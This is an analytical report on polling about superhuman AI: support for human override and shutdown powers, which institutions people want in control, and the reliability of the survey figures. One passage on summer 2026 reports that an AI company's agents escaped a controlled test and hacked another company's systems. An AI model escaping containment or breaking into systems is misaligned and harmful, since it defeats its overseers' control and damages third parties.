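The "never" in Pew's result covers all future AI, including superhuman AI, but people were predicting whether they would trust AI, not saying what it should be allowed to do. They were also answering about decisions made for them personally. Someone might refuse to let AI choose their medical treatment and still accept an AI that managed the electricity grid.

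People are also reluctant to take orders from AI. In the March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 80% said they would be unwilling to have a job where an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedule, while 15% said they would be willing. An AI would not need to be superhuman to do this, so the result suggests that many people object to AI directing humans even in fairly ordinary matters.

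Another way to limit delegation is to let each person refuse it. In a survey of 2,122 US adults by Johns Hopkins University researchers, more than 73% wanted a legal right to interact with a real person in medicine, court, schools and benefits, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026). People could still choose to deal with AI under such a right. It wouldn't guarantee a human decision, since the person they reached might have no power to change what the AI had decided.

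People can use a right like this only if they know AI is involved. In the Rutgers survey, 76% wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, and 77% wanted schools to do so for students. Fewer than 6% disagreed with either.

The AIMS statement "Robots/AIs should be subservient to humans" is about rank rather than any one power. A truly subservient AI would presumably accept all four powers. Pauketat and colleagues concluded from the 2023 supplement that people support human control of AI. They also found that agreement with the subservience statement was not clearly related to how risky people thought AI was or how much they cared about its treatment. The statement may therefore measure a belief that humans rank above machines, which people can hold without fearing AI.

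The same survey suggests a possible limit on that belief. About half of respondents agreed that if a large language model develops the capacity to suffer, "we must respect their personhood". People who take this seriously might hesitate to shut such a model down, or want a good reason first. The survey had no question about shutdown, so it can't show how many would.

### When the AI is more accurate than people

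Hardly any of these questions describe an AI that makes better decisions than humans, although this is what would set superhuman AI apart. The March 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll came closest, asking people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, only 3% would rely solely on the AI, while 14% would rely solely on a human and 81% preferred a combination.

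Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said this desire for a human second opinion reflects a lack of trust in AI. That may be true of many respondents, but someone who cared only about accuracy could also have chosen the combination. A human and an AI may make different mistakes, so together they might catch more tumours than the better of the two would alone.

The question also doesn't cover cases where the human and the AI disagree, which are when the power to overrule matters. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 patients' scans, and the AI is right about 80 of them. Then 80 patients get the wrong result if the doctor always has the last word, compared with 20 if the AI does. The answers don't show whether the 81% who wanted both would still let the doctor overrule the AI if that meant more wrong results.

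Telling people that the AI is more accurate may still affect how much they delegate. Only 14% would keep AI out of reading scans, compared with the 45% to 54% in the Rutgers survey who would keep it out of decisions such as parole. But the tasks are very different, because whether a patient has a tumour is a factual question that doctors can often check later, while deciding who deserves parole is partly a moral judgement. People might exclude AI from parole decisions even if it predicted reoffending better than any judge.

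### Which AI people had in mind

The table sorts the main results by power and by the kind of AI in question.

| Power | Survey | Result | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving beforehand | Rutgers, July 2026 | Fewer than 10% would let AI decide alone on hiring, loans or parole | Mainly today's tools |
| Approving beforehand | King and Gavazzi, April–May 2026 | More than 70% named human oversight of critical decisions | Mainly today's tools |
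| Overruling | Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 85% agreed that humans should be able to override AI | AI in general |
| Shutting down | Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 83% agreed that operators must be able to shut it down | "Powerful" AI |
| Shutting down | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 86% agreed that there should be a guaranteed off switch | "The most powerful" AI |
| Delegating | McClain and colleagues, August 2024 | 63% would never trust AI with important decisions for them | Any future AI |
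| Delegating | Johns Hopkins, in The Independent, 2026 | More than 73% wanted a legal right to a real person | Mainly today's tools |

None of these questions specifies superhuman AI. "The most powerful AI systems" would include it once it existed, but a voter in June 2026 could just as easily have been thinking of the best chatbot available. Other questions in these surveys do specify AI smarter than humans, but they are about whether to build it. ControlAI's items on escape and self-improvement concern abilities an AI could have before becoming superhuman.

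The most specific evidence is about today's tools and is hard to apply to superhuman AI. People might demand more say over a superhuman AI because its mistakes could be far worse. They might demand less if they want AI kept out of hiring and loan decisions now because they think it gets too many of them wrong. But an AI that rarely made mistakes still wouldn't satisfy people who think only a human should judge another human.

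## Which humans do people want in control?

People who insist that a human have the final say over AI may also have strong views about which human. A superhuman AI would be under human control whether it obeyed one company's chief executive, a president, an international agency or the result of a referendum. Most of the questions on off switches and overrides mention only "humans" or "operators", so respondents could picture whoever they trusted most.

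Deciding whether to build a superhuman AI, writing its rules, and running it are also different jobs. Pollsters have asked who should do each one, but the answer choices differed from job to job.

### Deciding whether to build it

In its 2025 survey, Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. International scientific organisations came first, followed by national regulatory agencies, independent scientific organisations and the technology companies developing the AI.

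The Future of Life Institute describes national agencies as a "very close second" and says that about half of adults favoured scientific organisations of one kind or the other. Scientists would probably have led clearly if the survey had offered a single option for them. But no international scientific organisation can order a company to stop building an AI. People who want scientists to decide would need governments to enforce the decision, and may not have thought about which governments.

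The ranking changes with how much people know about current AI, as measured by Bryson Gillette's test.

| Score on the knowledge test | First choice for superhuman AI | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| High (24% of adults) | International scientific organisations | Independent scientific organisations |
| Moderate (61%) | National regulatory agencies | International scientific organisations |
| Low (15%) | Technology companies developing it | National regulatory agencies |

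The low-scoring group has only about 300 people, so if the companies' lead was small, it could be due to chance. Careless answering is less likely to explain it, because random clicks would spread across all the options. The low scorers also trusted AI company executives and engineers as much as university researchers for safety guidance, which suggests that they really are more comfortable with the companies.

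People's views on who should decide also vary with their views on whether to build superhuman AI. People who were happy with the current development of superhuman AI wanted the companies to decide. The "ambiguous" group would let companies decide about expert-level AI but wanted national regulators to decide about superhuman AI.

International control is less popular when it involves other governments. In a June 2026 AI Policy Institute poll, 55% supported the US working with other countries on shared safety standards for advanced AI, and 26% opposed it. Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* (2026) reports a closer result from a May poll of 1,002 registered voters, in which 51% wanted the US to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. About 6 in 10 Democrats chose coordination, and about 6 in 10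 Republicans chose independence. The AI Policy Institute's question mentioned "coordinating with allies", which may have made cooperation sound safer.

### Running it

For *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (2026), Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle of RAND, an American research organisation, surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025. They asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above".

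More people chose "None of the above" than any other answer. Among those who chose a specific arrangement, more than half chose one of the two partnerships, while private firms and the US government had moderate support.

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could also mean that someone trusts nobody on the list or doesn't want anyone to operate such a system. Their statistical model, which compares each choice with "none of the above", gives some evidence about this. Each extra point that people gave to the importance of monitoring AI, on a ten-point scale, was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", and about 9% lower odds of choosing private firms over it.

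So people who chose "none of the above" cared less about monitoring than supporters of a multinational partnership did, but more than supporters of private firms did. If most of them had been alarmed people who trusted nobody, they would probably have cared about monitoring more than either group. More likely, some had no view and others rejected every candidate.

The popularity of partnerships is surprising because the same respondents cared a lot about national competition. Some 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that highly. The people most concerned about China were more likely to choose the US government or private firms, but they were not clearly more or less likely to support either partnership.

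### Government or companies

When the choice is only between government and companies, most people choose government. In its June 2026 survey, the AI Policy Institute told voters that some people want companies to lead on safety standards because companies understand the technology best, and that others want a stronger role for government because the risks could affect the public and national security. Given these arguments, 62% preferred to have the federal government set and check the standards, and 24% preferred to have companies do it themselves. Majorities of Democrats (67%), Republicans (61%) and independents (57%) chose the government option.

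Under both options, the same body writes the standards and checks them. A voter who wanted companies to write them and an outside auditor to check them had to choose something else. Many people might like that arrangement. In the Future of Life Institute's February 2026 poll, 77% agreed that highly autonomous AI should require a review before development and independent oversight with real authority, rather than just industry self-regulation.

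Voters can want government-led standards even when they dislike the current government. In the AI Policy Institute's sample, 94% of Democrats disapproved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 67% wanted government-led standards, so at least 61% held both views (94 + 67 − 100). They may have been thinking of civil servants or future governments, or they may have distrusted companies more than they distrusted the president.

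Older evidence suggests that Americans didn't trust governments more than companies on AI. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 2023 AIMS supplement, in which people rated their trust in various "parts" of AI systems from 1 to 7. Governments averaged 3.09 and companies 3.42. The gap is too large to be chance, but some people may have rated governments low because it was odd to call them a part of an AI system.

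The same respondents were more positive about what governments could do. Their average answer was 4.79 on whether governments have the power to enforce AI regulations effectively, where 4 is the midpoint between disagreeing and agreeing. People can doubt a government's motives and still want it to regulate AI because it can force companies to comply. Pauketat and colleagues also noted that respondents championed government-led regulation despite low trust in governments.

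Bullock and colleagues report that people who trust government more are more likely to support slowing AI down and banning its most advanced forms. This holds only after adjusting for trust in companies and in AI itself. Without the adjustment, their index of trust in government had almost no correlation with support for bans (−0.01). People who trusted governments also tended to trust AI companies, and trust in companies went with less support for bans. Support seems to depend on whether someone trusts government more than they trust the companies.

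"Government" can also include bodies that people trust to different degrees. According to AI Impacts, GovAI's 2018 survey found that Americans trusted university researchers and the US military to develop AI more than they trusted technology companies or the rest of the government. The survey long predates ChatGPT, but it's a reason not to treat a preference for "the government" as a preference for any particular part of it.

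### Concentrated power

In Bryson Gillette's survey, 65% of adults said the concentration of power in the hands of whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it. The share was 75% among people who scored high on the knowledge test and 48% among low scorers. Respondents rated every risk similarly, so the 65% is weak evidence that they worry about concentrated power in particular.

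A YouGov survey from March 2025 distinguishes between these worries more clearly. The Future of Life Institute reports that 74% of adults in that survey were concerned about AI concentrating power in technology companies, while 37% were concerned that AI could end the human race. People may find it easier to imagine powerful technology companies, which already exist, than human extinction.

People who worry about power have a reason to object even to a superhuman AI that humans can control. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 66% of adults called AI becoming impossible to control a good reason not to build it, and 65% said the same of the reason about power, so at least 31% accepted both (66 + 65 − 100).

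When the Future of Life Institute made voters choose between two statements in February 2026, 69% wanted to prevent AI monopolies and make sure the benefits were shared broadly, while 16% thought that concentration was natural and that policy shouldn't punish companies for their size. However, the question was mostly about markets and money. If five rival companies each had a superhuman AI, there would be no monopoly, but the public might have no more say over those AIs than over a monopolist's.

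In the same poll, 72% agreed that AI companies must not have "undue influence" over the rules that govern them. The word "undue" makes this hard to disagree with, since someone who thinks companies should help write the rules could consider that influence appropriate.

### Distrust of the people in charge

AI companies make most of the everyday decisions about the most capable AI systems, and few people trust them to do it well. Sentience Institute's *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT* (2023) reports that 27% of US adults in the AIMS supplement trusted the creators of an AI to keep control of its current and future versions, and 23% trusted AI companies to put safety ahead of profits.

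According to Bullock and colleagues, the first question was whether creators "can control all current and future versions of the AI", which is a high standard. Respondents could also say they were not sure, so the other 73% weren't all distrustful. The question was also about ability, so a person could answer "no" and still think the creators were honest and careful.

The 27% figure has no direct follow-up because Pauketat and colleagues designed the supplement as a one-time survey. The Future of Life Institute cites a later survey with a broader question, an April 2025 Pew Research Center study in which 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

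Britons seem at least as sceptical. Perrigo reports that 9% of respondents to ControlAI's January 2025 poll trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation. That question is about lobbying, and people could trust an executive to run an AI system safely but still expect that executive to argue for weak rules. In the same poll, 74% supported making the AI Safety Institute a regulator by law, which means many of those who distrusted the executives would give a public body more power.

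These answers suggest that people want human control but don't want the humans who now have most of it to keep it. Those two views are compatible if people want to transfer control to someone else, and the support for regulators and scientists suggests that many do. They are also compatible if people want several bodies to keep each other in check, which fits the preference for partnerships in the RAND survey and the AI Policy Institute's finding that only 16% of voters would bar individual states from regulating AI.

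But one in five adults in the Bryson Gillette survey trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. The share was 26% among people who scored high on the knowledge test and 35% among those who had never used AI. People who want a human in control but trust no available human may be satisfied only if nobody builds superhuman AI.

### Control by no one, or by everyone

None of these polls asked people to compare a superhuman AI controlled by a company or government they distrust with one that no human controls. The RAND survey probably came closest, since it offered "no oversight necessary" as an answer alongside governments and firms. But without oversight, whoever operated the AI would still control it.

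The Future of Life Institute's question on independence, in which 77% chose human control and 11% chose more independence for AI, has the opposite problem. It includes the option of AI that acts more freely, but it doesn't specify which humans would be in control. Some of the 77% might hesitate if the choice were between an AI that made its own decisions and one that obeyed a dictator. Others would still want a human in charge, perhaps because people can overthrow a dictator or because dictators eventually die. The polls can't show how large either group is.

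There is a similar gap in the polling on direct public votes. The four leading choices in Bryson Gillette's poll are all organisations, and the RAND survey didn't offer a public vote as an option. The nearest case is the Statement on Superintelligence, which Transformer quotes as making "strong public buy-in" a condition. In the Future of Life Institute's February 2026 poll, 69% agreed with a close version of the Statement.

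That question combined public support with a scientific consensus, so it doesn't show how many voters care about the public's consent. Some may have agreed only because it required scientific consensus. The conditions could also conflict, for example if scientists agreed that a system was safe but most of the public still didn't want it. The prohibition would then continue under the Statement, but people who want scientific organisations to decide might think it should end.

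"Buy-in" is also much vaguer than a vote. A referendum has a date, a question and a threshold, whereas supporters of superhuman AI could claim buy-in after a favourable poll while its opponents pointed to a different one. The Statement doesn't specify whether the public in question is one country's or the world's. It gives that public a veto only over lifting the ban, so people who had agreed to the building of a superhuman AI would have no guaranteed say in what its owners did with it afterwards.

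## How far can these figures be trusted?

Supporters and opponents of superhuman AI could each cite a poll as proof of what the public wants, but the polls may be weak evidence. The samples may be too small or unrepresentative, and respondents may agree with whatever statement they are shown. Campaigners paid for most of the questions, and many respondents may have had no opinion until a pollster asked.

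### Chance and weighting

The margin of error that Bryson Gillette published for the 2025 survey barely accounts for weighting, while the AI Policy Institute's margin for June 2026 is about a percentage point wider than the simple formula gives.

The subgroup sizes in the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) help explain the wider margin. Only 55 of the 1,007 voters were Hispanic, but Hispanic voters make up 11% of the weighted sample, so each counts about twice. If those 55 people were unusual, they would distort the total about twice as much as they would without weighting.

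Not all pollsters allow for this. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for an American advocacy group, and Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* (2026) give the simple margin. The AI Policy Institute's *Generic Toplines* (2026), the July survey by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) and the AP-NORC poll described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) give wider ones. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's margin (2026) is the easiest to check because the center publishes its design effect, 1.67. Multiplying the simple margin of 2.7 by the square root of 1.67, about 1.29, gives the published 3.5.

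| Poll | Sample | Margin from the formula | Published margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Demand Progress, September 2025 | 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Fox News, January 2026 | 1,005 | 3.1 | 3 |
| AI Policy Institute, January 2026 | 2,830 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | 3.1 | 4.2 |
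| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, July 2026 | 963 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| CBS News, September 2026 | 2,051 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| AP-NORC, in Labow, September 2026 | 2,140 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

Campaign groups are not consistently worse at reporting margins of error. The Future of Life Institute gives the widest margin in the table, while Fox News, which doesn't campaign on AI risk, gives the simple one.

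If weighting reduced the precision of Bryson Gillette's poll as much as it did Annenberg's, the true margin of error would be 2.8 points. If the reduction matched that in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 poll, the margin would be 3.3. A reader could reasonably use three points instead of 2.2. The 64% who opposed building superhuman AI now would still be a clear majority.

### Differences that are too small to matter

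When two polls are compared, chance errors in both affect the difference between their results. If the polls have margins of error m₁ and m₂, the margin for the difference is roughly √(m₁² + m₂²). For two polls of about 1,000 people with margins like the AI Policy Institute's, this is about six points, so a smaller difference could easily be due to chance.

In 2023, 63% of American voters favoured preventing superintelligence, and in 2025, 60% of Britons favoured prohibiting smarter-than-human AI. Even if the questions had been identical, the three-point gap would be too small to show that Americans were more opposed.

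Comparing two answers to the same question needs a different formula, because a person who picks one answer can't pick the other:

1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) / n)

In the 2025 survey, 30% said that superhuman AI should never be built and 34% wanted confirmation of control first. The formula gives a margin of 3.5 points for the gap between them, or about 4.5 with a design effect like Annenberg's. Both groups are large, but the 4-point gap falls between those two margins, so the survey doesn't establish that more people want a conditional prohibition than a permanent one.

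Party differences need even more caution. The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 sample had 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans. The parties differed by 17 points on whether they preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation, a gap too wide to be chance. When the alternative was safety standards, 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose the ban. The margin of error for that 8-point gap is also about 8 points after allowing for weighting, so the parties may not really have differed.

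### Who answers

Margins of error don't cover the risk that the people who answered don't represent the public. Bryson Gillette says that it selected all its respondents at random, but it reached them by text message and through a panel. A random sample of a list represents only the people on that list, who may not resemble the country. People who reply to a pollster's text may also differ from people who ignore it.

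Polls with better samples than these surveys also found that most people want more caution. AP-NORC draws on a panel that NORC recruited by random sampling, and Quinnipiac dials random telephone numbers. The general wariness in the campaign groups' polls is therefore not just a product of who joins online panels. But AP-NORC and Quinnipiac asked about AI in general or "powerful" AI, so their results can't confirm the exact figures for superhuman AI.

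A large number of answers doesn't make up for a bad sample. In September 2025, the website Live Science invited its readers to vote on the future of AI. Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'* reports that 1,787 of them did. Of these, 46% wanted to stop AI development now, 30% wanted to delay it until safeguards existed, and 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. Another 5% thought the question didn't matter because AI would never get that far.

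The formula gives this poll a margin of error of 2.3 points, but that number is meaningless because the voters selected themselves. They were readers of a science website who cared enough about AI to vote. The article that invited them, Live Science's *Do you think we should stop the progress of AI*, asked whether to stop AI before it could "snuff us out at the snap of its fingers". The vote isn't evidence of what the public thinks, although it happens to point in the same direction as the proper polls.

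### Agreeing with everything

Respondents to Bryson Gillette's poll could support several approaches to advanced AI at once. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 73% supported heavy regulation, about the same share supported regulation like that of pharmaceuticals, and 64% supported an immediate pause.

The three most popular approaches in Bryson Gillette's report also include "regulation like software". It ranked above an immediate pause, which 64% supported, so at least 64% must have supported regulating AI like software. This fits oddly with the other two approaches. A drug company has to complete trials and get approval before it can sell a drug, while a software company can usually release a program without asking anyone. Yet at least 37% of adults must have supported treating AI both like drugs and like software (73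 + 64 − 100). By the same arithmetic, at least 28% supported both an immediate pause and regulation like software.

Some of these people were probably agreeing with whatever they read. Others may have noticed only the word "regulation" and thought any kind would be better than the present situation. In both cases, their support for one approach doesn't show that they preferred it to the others.

Answers from the least informed respondents are a clearer sign of acquiescence. Among people with low scores on Bryson Gillette's knowledge test, 39% supported unrestricted development of "advanced" AI, although the group's two most popular approaches were heavy regulation and an immediate pause. When the firm had people pick a single position on superhuman AI, only 23% of low scorers chose normal or fastest development. The 16-point drop is too large to be due to chance in a group of about 300. Part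 of it may reflect the difference between "advanced" and superhuman AI, but much of it probably occurred because people could no longer support several approaches at once.

People who work in AI gave overlapping answers too. Heavy regulation was their most popular approach, but 52% of them supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have supported both.

The Future of Life Institute's February 2026 poll should be read with caution for a different reason. Voters rated 32 principles in a row, all favouring limits or duties for AI or the companies that make it, and about two-thirds or more agreed with each. Between 1% and 4% strongly disagreed with each of the first seven principles, but 8% strongly disagreed with a later one, that companies must not exploit children through AI.

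It is hard to believe that one voter in twelve wants companies to exploit children. Some may have misread the "not", but 8% also strongly disagreed with the simple positive statement that people should have power over their personal data. More likely, some voters had stopped reading and were clicking the same column each time. If some were clicking "strongly disagree", others were probably clicking "strongly agree", and their answers would look just like sincere ones.

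The poll gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, but this evidently didn't eliminate careless clicking. The prohibition on superintelligence came third in the list, when only 2% were strongly disagreeing, so careless clicking probably affected it less than it affected the later principles.

### Why forced choices help only partly

Agreement also tends to be lower when respondents read the case against a proposal. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, between 82% and 86% of voters agreed with each of three statements about control, which came without counterarguments. When the same voters read arguments for and against several policies, support was 59% for government safety testing, 64% for export controls, 65% for a formal safety review, 69% for protecting whistleblowers and 70% for cybersecurity requirements.

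These proposals concern different things, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the format. But opposition was also higher, at 14% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% for the bare statements. Eighty-two percent of voters wanted companies to show they could control AI smarter than humans before building it. That share would probably have been lower if voters had read that waiting might let another country build it first.

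A forced choice goes further and rules out acquiescence, because people inclined to agree can't agree with both statements. In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave voters six pairs of statements, and in each pair between 69% and 80% chose the more cautious one.

The survey's design could also have raised support for the cautious statements. The cautious statement came first in all six pairs, so anyone who always clicked the first option would have chosen it every time. The institute also wrote both statements in each pair. In the broadest pair, the cautious statement began "AI should serve people, not replace them", while the other favoured keeping "liability narrow". Few supporters of fast AI development would make their case that way.

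The order of the options probably didn't matter much. In most of the AI Policy Institute's forced choices, the cautious option came second, at least in the published version, and still won by a wide margin. For example, 65% chose compulsory safety reviews and 22% chose voluntary ones. The choice of alternative is a bigger problem, as the large swing in support for a ban on more powerful AI showed.

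People can have good reason to agree with two statements that seem to conflict. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. At least 21% therefore expected both, which is a sensible view. A question that made people choose between harm and value would hide this overlap.

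### Who paid for the poll

A campaign group could affect the figures by choosing which questions to ask, how to word them, or which results to publish. The best available test is to compare its results with an independent pollster's on a similar question.

Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports a 2023 AI Policy Institute poll of 1,001 Americans about the speed of AI development. Quinnipiac also asked about the speed of AI development in September 2026. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers another independent poll, a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults conducted that same month.

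| Subject | Campaign group's poll | Independent poll |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of development | Vox, 2023: 72% slow down, 8% speed up | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026: 77% stop or slow down, 5% speed up |
| Independent safety standards | Future of Life Institute, February 2026: 72% agree, 12% disagree | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026: 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Safety or speed | AI Policy Institute, June 2026: 69% focus on safety review, 19% on helping companies develop AI quickly | The Straits Times, September 2026: 73% develop AI safely, 23% stay ahead of other countries |
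| A pause | Future of Life Institute, 2025: 64% support | The Blaze, September 2026: 48% pause, 31% continue |

On the first three subjects, the independent pollsters found at least as much caution as the campaign groups. Quinnipiac found more support for safety standards than the Future of Life Institute did, even though only Quinnipiac's question mentioned that the standards might slow development. Part of the gap comes from people who didn't take a side, who made up 16% of the institute's online poll and about 5% of Quinnipiac's. Among those who did, support was about 86% in the institute's poll and about 91% in Quinnipiac's.

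The comparison is imperfect because the two polls on speed are three years apart, and opinion may have changed in that time. Still, if campaign groups routinely inflated their figures by 20 points, a gap should have appeared in at least one of these three rows.

The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found support for a pause 16 points higher than the Politico poll did, but the question format could explain the gap. The institute's respondents could support a pause along with other approaches, while Politico's had to weigh it against continuing development.

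In an earlier example, from April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) repeated a YouGov question about pausing some AI research. The research organisation thought its estimates might inform advocacy on AI risk. In one version of the question, YouGov mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" had, and added that others disagreed. It polled 2,444 US adults from an online pool and adjusted the results to match the population.

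In this more neutral version, 51% supported the pause and 25% opposed it, while 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. YouGov had found 58% to 61% in support and 19% to 23% opposed. Wording may explain the seven-to-ten-point drop in support, as Rethink Priorities suggests, but one of YouGov's versions also included a statement of opposition and still got 60% support. Differences between the two organisations' samples may therefore have contributed too. More people supported the pause than opposed it in every version.

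In this case, a group with an interest in AI risk published a lower figure than a commercial pollster did. A sponsor's motives don't determine the result, at least when the sponsor is testing someone else's question.

Other pollsters can disagree by more than this. In January 2023, Monmouth University found 55% in favour of a federal agency to regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, with 41% opposed. Three months later, Rethink Priorities used very similar wording and found 70% in favour and 21% opposed. The gap was even wider on whether AI would do more good than harm, which 9% expected in Monmouth's poll and 48% in Rethink Priorities'. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made people imagine something more frightening, and the two polls offered different answer scales.

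Sponsors probably influence results most by choosing what to ask about. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 84% agreed that there was a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI and that Congress should address it. But in September only a third of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll were more concerned about autonomous AI agents than about humans misusing AI. When CBS News asked about the two dangers separately, most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but a larger majority worried that people would use it to harm others.

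People do worry about AI acting alone, but a reader who saw only the campaign groups' polls might think this was the public's main concern. The independent polls don't directly test the most important campaign figures, because they don't repeat the question about waiting until superhuman AI is controllable.

Selective publication is harder to rule out, because outsiders can't know how many polls a campaign group left unpublished. The AI Policy Institute did publish the finding that only 21% preferred a temporary ban to standards, which a group determined to show support for bans would have left out. The clearest distortion of the 2025 poll came later, when campaigners and journalists described the 64% as a demand for proof.

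### Opinions that people rarely think about

People can answer a question about superhuman AI sincerely and then give it little further thought. In the 2023 poll by Rethink Priorities, 72% of adults said they worried little or not at all in daily life about AI's negative effects, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. Since 51% supported a pause, at least 23% supported it without worrying much about AI.

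People can support a pause while rarely worrying about AI, just as most people rarely worry about plane crashes but want governments to inspect planes. Still, their lack of worry suggests that the pause wasn't a pressing issue for many supporters, who might not change their vote over it or defend it against a good counterargument. Rethink Priorities itself warned that surveys on such an unfamiliar subject might be recording "pseudo-opinions", answers people make up on the spot.

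The organisation also asked respondents to guess what others believed, in case some were understating their own fear of extinction to avoid seeming unhinged. About 9% thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and the median guess for the share of Americans who thought so was 13%. The small gap could mean that a few people were holding back, or that people guess badly.

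Polls in 2026 asked about concern rather than daily worry, and the results vary a great deal with the question:

- Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI in Quinnipiac's March poll.
- In a survey of 1,099 adult citizens that ended on 2 April, YouGov (2026) let people choose several feelings about advances in AI from a list, and 47% chose "concerned".
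- In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 56% were somewhat or mostly concerned, on a scale that ran from excited to concerned.

Opinion can't have changed that much in three months. People who tell an interviewer they are "somewhat concerned" may not use those words unprompted. None of these figures shows that the 72% who rarely worried in 2023 have become a minority, although that could easily have happened.

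### Did the incidents of summer 2026 change anything?

Events in 2026 made AI risk more concrete. OpenAI revealed over the summer that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. In September, a researcher at Anthropic publicly quit because he feared AI could wipe out humanity. The Straits Times reports that 69% of Americans had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight.

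Answers to questions that pollsters asked both before and after the summer changed little. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September, a difference within the margin of error of nearly five points. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September. This was the highest since the series began in March, but the rise could also be due to chance if the samples were of similar size.

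Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a bigger, earlier change, describing the 55% in March as an 11% increase since April 2025, presumably meaning 11 points. But in Pew Research Center (2026) polls, the share more concerned than excited about AI in daily life barely changed over much the same period, from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026. The 2026 poll ended on 28 June, so it is a useful baseline for later surveys.

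Alarm about extinction seems to have grown since 2023, though not necessarily because of the summer. A YouGov poll in spring 2023 found 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival. "Potentially threaten" is easier to worry about than "end", so some of the increase comes from the wording. But the share who were very concerned doubled, which is hard to explain by wording alone.

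These questions measure how many people are worried, but not how firmly they hold their views. The incidents could have made people who were already worried much more certain without changing the totals. Many people may also have followed the news for a week and then lost interest.

One reason to expect views to change is that most people haven't yet tied them to a party. Labow reports that 39% trusted neither party to do a better job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, finds the lack of polarisation on AI striking and says the public is "waiting to see what politicians will do".

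Politicians have started to take sides. Donald Trump has rejected Bernie Sanders' proposed ban on superintelligence because he wants America to lead the AI race. In June, Democrats and Republicans were only a point apart on whether companies should show they can control AI smarter than humans before building it. In AP-NORC's September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The questions were different, so the results don't prove that the parties are moving apart. But if Republican voters came to see caution about superhuman AI as a Democratic cause, bipartisan support for it could shrink quickly.

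## What long-run arrangement do the answers point to?

Even if the polls were perfectly accurate, they would not show what long-term relationship people want with superhuman AI. Most of the questions are about whether to build it now or whether humans should have a particular power over it, and people who picture very different futures can give the same answers.

At least four lasting arrangements are possible. People might never build superhuman AI. They might build it but use it only as a tool that gives advice and carries out orders while humans make the decisions. They might delegate widely, letting AI run hospitals, courts or power grids without asking permission, but keep the ability to overrule it and take the work back. Or AI might hold authority that humans can't revoke, so that nobody could overturn some of its decisions or shut it down. Someone might favor this last arrangement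 if they thought a wise AI would prevent wars better than governments that could switch it off.

Humans keep final control if AI is a tool or if they can take back any authority they give it. They lose final control if they give AI authority they can't take back, and the issue doesn't arise if nobody builds superhuman AI.

| Arrangement | Answers that fit it | Answers that count against it | Hard to tell apart from |
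|---|---|---|---|
| No superhuman AI ever | 30% told Bryson Gillette that it should never be developed | 34% in the same survey would develop it after confirming control | A tool, because supporters of either can want developers to wait for proof |
| A tool under human command | Fewer than 10% in the Rutgers survey would let AI decide alone on hiring, loans or parole | The same 30% who said "never" | Revocable delegation, because humans can overrule AI under both |
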